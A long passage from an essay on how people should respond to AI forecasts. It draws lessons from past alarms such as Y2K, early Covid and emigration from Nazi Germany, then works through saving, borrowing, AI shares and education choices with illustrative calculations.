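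It made sense for the followers to spend their savings given what they believed, but they were wrong to believe it. Camping had derived the date by adding up intervals between biblical events, he had already suggested September 1994 as a possible date, and most Christian authorities rejected his reasoning. Because the followers were nearly certain, hedging seemed pointless to them. Even by her own beliefs, a follower who kept a tenth of her savings would have lost almost nothing, and she would have had some money to live on in June.

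### Who left Nazi Germany, and when?

In 1933, the year Hitler took power, about 503,000 people in Germany gave their religion as Jewish in the census. More than two-thirds of the Jewish community was still in the country at the end of 1938. The two main explanations historians have offered are that Jews underestimated the danger and that barriers kept them from leaving.

In *The Refugee's Dilemma*, Buggle, Mayer and colleagues tried to measure how much each explanation mattered. They used a list of Jewish residents that the German Federal Archives compiled from more than a thousand sources. Their main analysis covers 173,816 adults whose date of emigration or deportation is known. The list does not record education, income or wealth, so they could not tell whether money helped people leave.

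Emigrants were on average almost ten years younger than those who stayed, and more of them were men. Few left in the first years. Many Jews expected the regime to be short-lived, and leaving meant giving up a home, relatives and often a profession. A lawyer trained in German law, for example, could not practise in New York. Emigrants also lost most of their money. One estimate puts the effective tax on them at 77% between 1933 and 1937, once restrictions on moving assets abroad are counted.

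What happened to people's acquaintances strongly affected whether they left. To separate people's influence on each other from conditions that affected a whole town, Buggle and colleagues linked each person to Jews of similar age who were born in the same place but now lived elsewhere in Germany. People were more likely to leave after the authorities had detained some of these peers or after some had emigrated. If the share of peers who had emigrated was 16 percentage points higher, a person's chance of emigrating in a given year rose by 1.1 points, compared with an average of 5.5%.

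Peers who had emigrated could help with visas, housing and work in their new country. Their departure also made people more likely to leave for other countries, where those peers could offer no such help. A shrinking community offered less business and company to those who stayed, and each departure was a sign that someone else took the danger seriously. These effects are estimates, because the researchers had no record of who was friends with whom and inferred the links from birthplaces and ages.

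Leaving Germany early did not guarantee safety. Many emigrants went to neighbouring countries that Germany later occupied, and the Nazis deported 54% of those who had gone to the Netherlands and 36% of those who had gone to Belgium. About a tenth of deported people survived. These emigrants had understood the danger in Germany but had not foreseen how far it would spread.

Other governments were closing their borders. At the Evian conference in July 1938, only the Dominican Republic among 32 countries was willing to commit to taking more refugees. The American quota allowed about 27,000 immigrants a year from Germany and Austria, and in the early 1930s it went unfilled, partly because officials refused visas to people who might need public support. After the pogroms of November 1938, more than 300,000 people were waiting for American visas.

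The researchers used their model to estimate how many more people would have emigrated by 1941 if one circumstance had changed in 1936, soon after the Nuremberg Laws stripped Jews of citizenship. The ranges come from two ways of estimating the model.

| Change from 1936 | Additional emigrants | Reduction in deaths after deportation |
|---|---|---|
| Destination countries lift work restrictions | 12.2–20.3% | 5.9–10.2% |
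| Fares to all overseas ports fall by half | 9.7–13.8% | 5.7–8.0% |
| The United States admits 5,000 more people in 1936 | 8.5–13.6% | 5.1–7.8% |
| Palestine stays as attractive a destination as in 1935 | 7.3–10.5% | 4.4–6.1% |
| Jews see the threat of detention earlier | 2.6–4.3% | 1.3–2.2% |

On these figures, barriers abroad kept more people in Germany than misjudgement did. Buggle and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair. In the last scenario, people in 1936 behave as though the authorities had already detained 37% of their peers, a rate that only the worst-hit groups had reached by 1939. Someone who foresaw genocide would have been far more desperate to leave than someone who foresaw detention. But they would still have needed a visa, and nobody in 1936 could reasonably have foreseen the genocide.

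Many of those who stayed had no realistic way to leave, so it would be wrong to say that most of them under-reacted. Some could have left in 1933 or 1934 but waited to see whether the regime would last. The violence that later removed their doubt also sent hundreds of thousands of people to the same few consulates.

### Were early Covid-19 precautions panic?

In early 2020, people had weeks rather than years to decide how to respond to the new coronavirus. The Chinese authorities closed off Wuhan on 23 January, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. During February, many journalists and officials in Europe and North America still compared the virus to seasonal flu and treated people who stocked up on food or stopped shaking hands as alarmists. On 29 February, the US Surgeon General urged the public to stop buying masks, but on 3 April the US government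 advised everyone to cover their faces in public.

Early precautions against an epidemic look foolish because it spreads so quickly. If infections double every three days, a region with 10 cases will have about 10,000 after 30 days. Almost nobody knows anyone who is ill at the start, but by the end of the month shops may have empty shelves and hospitals may be full. A person who waits until a precaution seems normal will take it at the same time as everyone else.

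The people who dismissed the alarm had some past experience to support them. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003 before health authorities contained it. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was milder than governments had feared, and several were left with vaccine they could not use. But a household that doubted the worst reports could still have bought two weeks of extra food in February and eaten it if nothing happened. Doubt was a much better reason not to sell a house or leave a job than not to buy the food.

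Taiwan drew a different lesson from SARS, which had killed dozens of people there. Its officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and it recorded only seven Covid deaths in 2020. Early action was not the only reason, since Taiwan is an island and could control its borders, but the first checks cost very little compared with a national lockdown.

Some of what people did early was unhelpful or harmful. Many disinfected their groceries, which probably did little good, because the virus spreads mainly through the air. Officials also had a reason to advise against buying masks, since hospitals were short of them. Buying a few in early January, when shops had plenty, hardly affected anyone else, but buying several hundred in March made a shortage worse.

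It is hard to say how much households gained by preparing early. In rich countries, most food shortages were brief. Older or ill people who began avoiding crowds before they were told to probably gained the most, and they could do that without having stored anything.

### Did the Year 2000 repairs prevent a disaster?

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Programmers warned that this could stop payrolls, banks and power grids, and common estimates put the worldwide cost of repairs at $300 billion or more. There was little disruption on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that they had fallen for an expensive scare.

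A successful repair programme and a false alarm would have looked much the same that morning. The best evidence that the danger was real comes from failures in testing and in systems that nobody had properly fixed. Engineers could set the clock forward on a copy of a system, see what failed and repair it. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. An American ground station for spy satellites could not process images normally for several days.

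Critics point to countries such as Italy and Russia, which started repairs late or spent much less on them and still had few problems. This is good evidence against the most frightening predictions, but weaker evidence that the repairs were unnecessary. Some of these countries depended less on old computer systems and used software that companies elsewhere had already corrected. A small firm whose invoices had the wrong date could fix the program that week, but a large bank that lost track of millions of loans might not have recovered so easily.

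Repairing large, essential systems was probably worth the money, but some of the later spending, on equipment that nobody had shown to be faulty, probably was not. Nobody can put a reliable figure on either part, because no country with comparable systems left them all unrepaired.

Households had less information than engineers. Some Americans bought generators and months of food, and a few families moved to remote areas. The American Red Cross more modestly advised keeping several days' supplies, as people would for a storm. Those who followed this advice lost almost nothing when the power stayed on. The families who moved had paid to protect themselves against a collapse that would have required engineers to fail almost everywhere at once.

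The Year 2000 problem and Camping's prophecy both came with an exact date, so an exact date doesn't by itself make a prediction foolish. Engineers could test the Year 2000 prediction before the date, one system at a time. Predictions about AI are easier to test than Camping's but harder than the engineers'. METR and others can measure the length of tasks AI can complete, but nobody can test in advance how AI will affect the economy or human control.

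### How do people respond to warnings about AI?

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people take AI more seriously when experts say it will arrive soon. In March 2024, they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Some saw a forecast that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw none.

According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with earlier dates generally made people no more worried about losing jobs than forecasts with later dates. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that saw a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy views were no different. A university press release, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), describes workers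 as slightly more worried by a shorter timeline, which does not fit the abstract well.

ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that people who read a forecast for 2060, the most distant date, were more worried about losing their jobs within the next ten years than people who read one for 2026. The researchers suspect that many found the 2026 forecast unbelievable. If so, a warning that names the earliest date its writer considers possible may persuade fewer people, which is another reason to give a range of dates, as Ord does.

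This is only weak evidence that people are under-reacting. A short text from a stranger should not change anyone's mind much, and people who already expected automation had less reason to change their views. A person can also expect to lose her job to AI and still oppose a basic income. The survey took place before most of the recent progress in AI, and it measured opinions after a single exposure to the text. It did not record whether anyone later retrained, saved more or changed jobs.

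Direct experience may affect people differently from forecasts. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, some of whom were asked to use generative AI. Using it did not make them feel that their own jobs were at greater risk, and it improved their opinion of the technology, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. The two experiments differ in country, questions and treatment, so the contrast is only suggestive, but in both, people's sense of personal danger and their views on policy did not change together.

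### What separated good responses from bad ones?

People who responded well usually had evidence of a specific danger that they could check for themselves. German Jews could see the police detaining people they knew, engineers could watch a test system fail, and by late February 2020 anyone could follow what was happening in northern Italy's hospitals. The size of the predicted upheaval did not distinguish them from people who responded badly, since Camping's followers expected the largest upheaval of all and had the worst reasons for expecting it. For AI, this is a reason to pay more attention to changes in one's own occupation, or to measured progress on real work, than to the confidence of people predicting a date.

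Good responses often required little, but some required large sacrifices. A few days' supplies would have been sensible in both 1999 and 2020, even though only one of those years brought a disaster. A Jewish doctor who left Berlin in 1933 might have lost most of her savings and her right to practise, but leaving was still justified. The persecution had already begun, she could escape it by going abroad, and she might not get another chance. Few people considering a drastic step because of AI could justify it on all three grounds.

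Acting early matters most when many people will want the same thing later. Visas ran out in Germany, and masks ran out in 2020. By contrast, someone who saved too little because she feared nuclear war could start saving again when the danger receded, although she had lost years of interest. A person worried about AI can therefore sort her options by whether they are likely to remain available. While she waits for better evidence, she can more easily put off a training course offered every year than a job that someone else will take.

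All these conclusions depend on cases that are famous because of how they ended. If Hitler's government had collapsed in 1934, as many Germans expected, the first emigrants might now be examples of overreaction. If the 2020 virus had faded as SARS did, few people would remember who had bought extra food. Like the famous failed predictions, these cases cannot show how often acting on an alarm is worthwhile. Hindsight also makes the evidence look clearer than it was, because people remember the warnings that came true more easily than the reassurances that sounded just as convincing.

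The most trustworthy evidence comes from researchers who recorded what people believed and did before anyone knew the outcome. Russett and Slemrod asked about fear and saving while the danger of nuclear war was still unresolved, and Augenblick and colleagues finished their experiment a few days before Camping's date. Researchers could do the same for AI by asking the same people every few years when they expect it to transform the world and how they have already changed their lives because of it.

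## Should someone save, spend or borrow differently?

Most people who expect radical change should go on saving about as much as before, keep more of their savings where they can withdraw them easily, and not borrow in the hope that they will never have to repay. Savings would be of little use after extinction or in a world of abundance, but people would need them badly if they lost their jobs to AI and still had to pay for food and rent. The reasons to save less and to save more may roughly cancel out, though that depends on quantities nobody can estimate well.

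### What will savings be worth?

Suppose a woman of thirty-five puts money away for thirty years. Let *F* be the chance that transformative AI arrives in that time. Let *m* be the average value her savings would have if it did, relative to their value in a normal retirement. Compared with a world that was certain to stay normal, each unit she saves is worth

(1 − *F*) + *F* × *m*

On the curve fitted to Ord's distribution, *F* is 0.71.

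| *m* | Value of a unit saved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Someone who cuts her pension contributions in proportion to the chance of transformation is assuming that *m* is zero, meaning that money would be useless in every transformed world. If *m* is 1, the date of transformation doesn't affect her saving. The date also matters less to people who will need the money soon. For someone retiring in five years, *F* is only 0.21, so a unit saved keeps 79% of its value even if *m* is zero.

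Transformed worlds differ greatly, so *m* is itself an average. The figures here are invented.

| Transformed world | Share | Value of savings | Contribution to *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Abundance | 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wages lost, money still needed | 30% | 3 | 0.9 |
| Average | | | 1.0 |

The value of savings in each world depends on how much they have grown and how much their owner needs them. Suppose, as before, that utility rises with the logarithm of spending. In the abundant world, her savings might have grown ten times as much as usual while she had become fifty times as rich, so each unit she saved would matter a fifth as much. If she lost her wages and had to live on a third of what she had expected, each unit would matter three times as much. With these figures, *m* is 1 and she should not change her saving.

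That answer is fragile, as changing the inputs shows.

| Change | *m* | Value of a unit saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Savings worth 1.5 if wages are lost | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Savings worth 6 if wages are lost | 1.9 | 1.64 |
| Lost wages 15%, abundance 65% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Extinction 40%, abundance 30% | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Doubling the chance of extinction and lowering the chance of abundance to match hardly changes how much someone should save, because savings are worth little in either case. Two people who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone can therefore still have reason to save the same amount. Their chance of losing their wages in a world where money still counts matters much more, as does how poor they would then be.

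The result also depends on how strongly people dislike being poor. If the value of extra money falls with the square of spending, savings are worth nine times as much to someone living on a third of what she expected and almost nothing to someone fifty times as rich. In that case, *m* rises to 2.7 and a unit saved is worth 2.2. So a cautious person can have good reason to save more even if she thinks abundance is the most likely outcome.

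### Would money still matter?

The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI able to replace workers would make people less important to production and capital, such as factories and data centres, more important. Society would then have weaker incentives to look after people, and those who already held power would be harder to dislodge. This sounds like a reason to own some capital, although the author says the essay is not about whether individuals should save.

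A reader who commented on the essay thinks extra wealth would add little to anyone's life after AGI, since a person could do almost everything with half a planet that she could do with a whole one. That is a good argument against trying to become extremely rich, but it doesn't apply to someone with no wages or savings, who would be choosing between some money and none.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that even a small investment would be worth a lot if the economy grew a hundredfold, since $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million. Someone with no savings could stay as well off as today if 1% of wealth reached people like her through charity or government. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

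But even at 30% a year, the economy would take about seventeen and a half years to grow a hundredfold. A woman who lost her job as the boom began, and withdrew $25,000 at the start of each year, would need about $108,000 to live indefinitely on investments growing at 30% a year. If the boom began five years after she lost her job, and her money earned 5% a year until then, she would need about $200,000. Alexander accepts that people in the first industries affected may have a very bad time, perhaps for longer than their money lasts, and thinks this risk is worth saving for.

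Public support would reduce the amount she needed, but how much she received would depend on where she lived. A reader of *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* points out that most countries have no major AI companies to tax, so they might pay their citizens much less than the United States could. Owning capital might not protect her either, because governments might limit what it can be used for, as another comment on the same post suggests. People can also lose their savings quickly, as Russian families did after the revolution.

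### Would everyone race to save?

Two recent economic models cover parts of this problem. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models how households would behave if their wealth on the day transformative AI arrived determined how much of its labour they controlled. In the model, AI replaces all human workers on that day, and annual productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 30%. The total amount of labour stays fixed, so one household can get a larger share only if others get less. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer receives 10% more AI labour.

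Each household therefore has a reason to save more than its neighbours. But all households start with the same wealth and hold the same beliefs, so they all give up spending to save more, and none gets ahead. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma.

The competition also raises interest rates, because people will lend money that could buy them a larger share of AI labour only if borrowers pay them well. Maresca calculated the rates under two timelines, one based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and the other on Metaculus's.

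| Timeline | One-year rate, with competition | One-year rate, without | Thirty-year rate, with competition | Thirty-year rate, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 9.85% | 3.05% | 12.22% | 7.21% |
| Metaculus | 16.34% | 3.07% | 12.47% | 5.66% |

If wealth will determine who controls AI labour, households compete for that control and start by saving about 80% of what the economy produces. If it won't, they spend more than the economy produces for the first five to twelve years, using up capital because they expect to be much richer later. Whether people should save heavily or spend their capital thus depends on this one assumption, which nobody has been able to measure because it will depend on politics as well as markets.

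A household should not take the 80% saving rate as advice. Maresca admits that the model's saving rates are extreme. The model leaves out catastrophe, which would make savings less valuable, and it has no households that start out poorer, struggle to borrow or doubt that AI will matter. It also assumes that AI replaces everyone at once, so it omits any period in which only some people have lost their jobs. Actual interest rates have been far below those in the model, which suggests that few people are saving for this reason. In one respect, that gives a household that believes the model a stronger incentive to save, because it gains more relative to others when they are not doing the same. But it would still be relying on a guess about how the world will divide the income from AI.

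### Are AI shares a form of insurance?

If someone loses wages because of AI while AI companies grow richer, owning shares in those companies might make up for some of the loss. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this with a yearly chance of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by half but cuts the ordinary household's share in half. The household then consumes 25% less, while dividends from AI companies rise 3.2-fold and those from other companies rise by only 20%.

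Investors in the model pay extra for this protection. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares 13.3 times. If one singularity in five causes extinction, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because investors value the protection less when they may not survive to use it.

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote only the preface and most of one appendix. AI agents generated the rest from an outline, and Chen warns that it contains minor mathematical errors and one incorrect proposition. That proposition is about blocking AI development, not the price of shares. The central idea comes from earlier research on how innovation displaces workers and existing firms, not from the agents.

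The model may help explain why AI shares are expensive, but it does not calculate how many a household should buy. Buyers would pay for the insurance through a higher share price. In the example without extinction risk, AI shares yield 3.8% a year in dividends before any singularity, compared with 7.5% for other shares. The protection is also incomplete, because ordinary investors cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that do not exist yet. Alexander's $25,000 might therefore grow more slowly than the economy if new companies produce most of the growth.

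AI shares are more useful as insurance to a translator who expects AI to reduce her wages than to a programmer whose employer already pays her partly in them. If the AI industry collapsed, the programmer could lose her job and her savings in the same month. Alexander recommends against putting everything into AI shares, and a broad index fund already includes many of them. Mowshowitz objects that buying shares in an AI company that is short of money helps it speed up a dangerous technology. He makes an exception for most of the largest technology companies, which have so much cash that their share price hardly affects what they can fund.

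### What do people advise, and what do some do?

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and John-Clark Levin both take an early AGI seriously, but they give nearly opposite advice about saving. Todd (2024) argues in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* that large savings are critical protection if wages collapse. He again listed saving and investing as personal preparations in the Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning Robots and How to Prepare for AGI with Benjamin Todd*. Levin tells readers to take the family trip to Italy now. Tangermann reports in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* that some researchers, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have gone further and stopped saving for old age altogether.

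| | Saving | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Almost as much as in a normal world | Nothing you plan never to repay; a mortgage is acceptable |
| Todd | More | Long-term debt at a fixed rate may pay off |
| Levin | Less, but keep an emergency fund | Don't max out the credit cards |
| Researchers in Tangermann's report | Nothing for retirement | Not stated |

Levin concludes that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar now than after 2050, because he puts the chance of AGI above 50% before 2030 and above 80% before 2037, and expects it to go either very well or very badly. If *F* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.1, a unit saved for thirty years is worth only 0.19. Ord's distribution, by contrast, gives a thirty-year-old a 29% chance of reaching sixty without seeing transformative AI, in which case she will need the money for ordinary reasons.

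When a reader objected that people would need capital once their labour was worth nothing, Levin replied that most people could not save enough before AGI arrives to live on for the rest of their lives. But savings that last three years are useful if help takes two years to arrive. Levin also expects automation to make most goods other than land and housing cheaper, so the same savings might last longer than they would today.

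None of this counts against the trip if she can afford it and would enjoy it. Mowshowitz also suggests doing the most important things on a bucket list early. He thinks, however, that living as though there were no tomorrow may be fun for a week or a month but feels empty after a year.

Saving nothing makes sense only if a person is nearly certain both that transformation will come before she retires and that money will then be useless. Even if *F* is 0.95 and *m* is 0.05, a unit saved is worth about a tenth of its normal value. That would justify saving much less, but the first few thousand would still be worth having, because an old person with nothing would need them badly. Some Americans who feared nuclear war seem to have saved less, and they still needed the money when they grew old.

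Optimism can lead people to the same mistake. *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports that Elon Musk said in January 2026 that "saving for retirement will be irrelevant" if his predictions about AI came true. He expects a universal high income. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, rejects the advice even though she is an AI optimist. The seven finance and AI specialists in Business Insider's *Do you trust AI enough to stop saving for retirement?* all recommended continuing to pay into pensions, and the article explains that the gains from AI may not reach everyone. People who received none of those gains would still need savings to live on, even if the average person became rich.

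Others over-react by trying to get rich in time. According to *The Permanent Grind Class*, people in Silicon Valley are working harder than ever because they fear AI will trap everyone without a fortune in a "permanent underclass". They usually name about $10 million as the minimum, and one wants $50 million so that his parents and siblings are safe too. Alexander mocks this goal in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, and thinks going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune would buy little except pride. The value of 3 in the calculation applies to money that keeps someone out of poverty, which the ten-millionth dollar doesn't do.

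### How costly is a wrong guess?

Since *m* is so uncertain, it is useful to know which saving rate does the least harm if the guess is wrong. Suppose a woman would save 15% of her income in a normal world, and utility is again logarithmic. If a unit saved is worth only 0.29 times its normal value, her best rate is about 5%. If it is worth 1.64 times its normal value, her best rate is about 22%. The table gives the cost of each rate as the share of her lifetime spending that she would have to give up to be equally badly off.

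| She saves | Savings worth 0.29 | Savings worth 1 | Savings worth 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| 15% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| 22% | 11% | 2% | 0% |

Saving the ordinary amount never turns out very badly. It has the mildest worst case, and also the smallest average loss if the three possibilities are equally likely. Saving 5% is a good choice only if savings turn out to be nearly useless, and it leaves her badly off if they turn out to be valuable. The calculation is simplified and its inputs are invented, but the pattern makes sense because saving far too little can leave a person poor for decades, while saving too much means missing some pleasures.

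Saving is also easier to reverse than spending. She can spend her savings later if abundance looks likely, but she cannot recover money she has already spent if her wages disappear.

Pension money is often easier to withdraw than people assume. Mowshowitz notes that Americans can empty a retirement account early in about a week if they pay a 10% penalty plus the income tax due. If the account's tax advantages are worth 1% a year, they make up for the penalty after about eleven years. A 50% employer match makes up for it immediately, if the worker can keep the match. Other countries have stricter rules, so savers there might reasonably put more into ordinary accounts.

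### Why not borrow and never repay?

Someone who expects the world to end before a debt is due may have reason to borrow. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet based on this idea with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for warning that AI may kill everyone. Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so the optimist has to pay first. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

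Money has to earn about 5.5% a year after inflation to double in thirteen years, so Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner said that, apart from the publicity, it was just a loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at 3% above inflation, he would have owed $147 instead of $200.

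The bet is also poor evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought the end of the world was. He wrote in the comments that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he half-jokingly asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival. He said the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes a second deal with the same deadline. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe $500 plus inflation. Because the money doubles in less than four years, Colbourn is paying more than 19% a year above inflation. Ignoring other ways to borrow, someone who values money equally now and in 2030 should accept such terms only if she thinks the world has more than a 50% chance of ending by then. Ord gives only about a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2029, and most of the transformed worlds he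 has in mind would still contain people.

Heavy borrowing fails mainly because most lenders would still expect repayment if AI transformed the world without causing extinction. Under the 2017 bet, Yudkowsky would likewise owe the money if any biological humans were still living on the Earth's surface, even if AI had taken every job. A borrower could repay easily if AI brought her abundance, but she would be in serious trouble if it took her wages, which is also when savings would help her most.

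Ordinary loans are even less suited to betting on extinction, because repayment starts almost immediately. Suppose someone borrows 50,000 at 8% and repays it in ten equal yearly instalments of about 7,450, for total interest of about 24,500. On Ord's curve, if a fifth of transformations caused extinction as soon as they arrived, she should expect to make more than nine and a half of the ten payments, saving about 3,400 on average. If every transformation caused immediate extinction, she would save about 17,000 on average, which is still less than the interest.

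Caplan thinks AI pessimists would borrow massively to enjoy their last years if they took their own view seriously, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone certain that everyone will be dead in three years, but a weak one to someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction at an unknown date. She may have good reason to warn others or change her work, but she still has an 80% chance of having to repay the loan.

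Lenders also limit how much anyone can gain from borrowing. Banks lend to people who have income or property to repay them with, so borrowing mostly lets people spend their own future money sooner. Mowshowitz argues that it does little to change when they run out of money. Readers of the Yudkowsky bet raised another worry for private lenders, which is that a person who truly expects the world to end may not keep anything to repay the debt with. This is a bigger concern for a debt of $200,000 than for one of $200.

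A long fixed-rate mortgage is the best case for borrowing. Suppose someone owes 100,000 for thirty years at 6%, and expectations of rapid growth then push interest rates up to 15%. Investing about 48,000 at the new rate, roughly half of what she owes, would cover all her remaining payments. Todd thinks such debt may be an advantage in an AI boom, and Mowshowitz makes an exception for mortgages.

But she would need to have the 48,000 and keep paying until rates rose. Higher rates might also reduce the price of her house, because buyers could borrow less. Mowshowitz doesn't think a borrower should rely on investors noticing AI in time to make her rich. A house also ties up money and makes it harder to move for work. Even if rates never rise, the mortgage makes sense for someone who wants the house and could keep paying through a long period without wages.

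### What holds on any timeline?

The case for keeping an emergency fund for the next year hardly depends on AI forecasts. Ord's curve gives about a 1% chance of transformative AI within one year, so the fund keeps almost all its usual value even if it would be useless after transformative AI arrived. Levin, who advises spending more, and Alexander, who thinks a little capital will eventually be plenty, both want people to have an emergency fund.

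A household that keeps 15,000 in a savings account instead of shares might give up 3% a year in returns, or 450. If losing a job would otherwise force it into expensive debt and a hurried move, together costing 9,000, the savings are worth keeping if the chance of job loss is above 5% a year. Many workers face a higher risk than that in a recession, whatever happens with AI. Someone in an occupation that AI is already changing has reason to save more, because finding work in a different field may take longer than finding another job in the same one.

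The reserve has to be accessible. A house is slow to sell, and AI shares may have lost half their value when their owner needs to sell. Once people have a reserve, they can split further savings between a pension and ordinary investments, which gives them tax advantages while keeping some of the money accessible. Those who expect to lose wages because of AI can hold some shares that would gain from it, as long as they could afford to lose most of that money.

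A plan is bad if it would ruin someone whose predicted date for radical change is wrong by a few years, whether she expects that change soon or much later. Taking out unsecured loans for pleasure, emptying a pension and putting everything into one company all carry this risk. Such a plan may cause little day-to-day hardship for years, which makes it tempting, but it would leave her few ways to recover at fifty-five.

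A credible guarantee of income would be a good reason for her to save less. If a government with the means to pay promised by law to replace most of the wages people lost to AI, the value of a unit saved in that world might fall from 3 to 1. Its overall value would then fall from 1 to 0.57, even if forecasts of AI had not changed.

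## Should someone change plans for education, work, family or health?

Most of these plans need to change only a little. A student who is close to graduating should usually finish, and someone who wants children should not count on future medicine to give her more time to have them. AI forecasts matter more to people choosing a long training program or a first occupation, because those choices take decades to yield their full benefits and are hard to redo.

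### Is it worth leaving university?

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 but left because she feared AI might kill her before she could graduate, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and has no plans to return to MIT.

Other students leave to found AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Forget Wall Street. Elite Students Are Spending Their Summers on Startup Dreams* describes Leïa Ryan, who took leave from Yale after her second year and co-founded a company that has raised $600,000. She expects never to go back because she thinks it would be irresponsible to study after taking investors' money. Gauri Kshettry, a Princeton student with a start-up, still wants a degree as a safety net. The venture capitalist Ann Miura-Ko told a group of student founders to stay in school because it is hard to tell which ideas will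 succeed. Her advice deserves some weight because investors like her make money when students found companies.

By itself, Blair's fear was a weak reason to leave. The curve fitted to Ord's distribution gives a student with two years left about a 5% chance of seeing transformative AI before she graduates, and a smaller chance of dying from it. A better reason would be that AI may make the degree worthless soon after she gets it.

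Suppose a student with two years left of her degree has an offer from a start-up. Finishing the degree would cost her 40,000 a year in fees and lost pay, and then raise her pay by 20,000 a year until transformative AI arrives. The start-up has a one in ten chance of success, which would be worth 500,000 to her, and she would know the result after a year. She loses the offer if she finishes her degree first, but she could take a year's leave to join the start-up and, if it fails, return and graduate a year late.

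In the table, transformative AI arrives in four years ("early"), in twenty ("late") or not during a 45-year working life. The probabilities come from Ord's curve, and the other figures are invented. Results are in thousands and are measured relative to leaving for good without the start-up.

| | Early (21%) | Late (60%) | Not in her career (19%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave for good | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
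| Take a year's leave | −4 | 284 | 734 | 309 |
| Finish now | −40 | 280 | 780 | 308 |

Leaving for good is the best choice only if she thinks early arrival is more than about 86% likely. Someone who agrees with the AI Futures forecasters might be that sure AI will soon be *able* to do graduates' work. But the degree keeps its value until employers stop paying graduates more, which could take longer.

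Taking leave and finishing are almost equally good, and the choice between them depends mainly on the start-up. If its chance of success were 20%, taking leave would be better by 22,000, but at 5%, finishing would be better by 9,000. If the degree raised her pay by less than about 7,000 a year, she would do better to leave for good than to finish. Interest at 3% a year would nearly halve the value of finishing, but leaving for good would still be the worst option.

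Taking leave is this attractive only if she can go back. Many American universities hold a student's place for a year or more, but she may lose a scholarship, and a foreign student may lose the right to stay in the country. Returning also becomes harder once she has employees or investors. There are no good figures on how many students who leave for AI start-ups eventually return.

A student who drops out of college gives up more than money. She could finish her degree at thirty, but Gupta (2026), in *Don’t drop out because an adult wants you to*, points out that nobody gets to repeat the first year of college or the friendships that form there, and her classmates would no longer be her own age. He doesn't object to students leaving for a project they care deeply about, but he worries about those who leave because investors have made staying feel like falling behind. Some of these investors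 offer money before a student even has an idea.

### Are young graduates already losing work to AI?

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

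Since November 2022, employment of these young workers had fallen by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations rather than losses in the exposed ones.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3% (Reporter.gr, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*), compared with 6.3% to 7.8% in earlier summers since 2022 (TechRadar,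 *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*).

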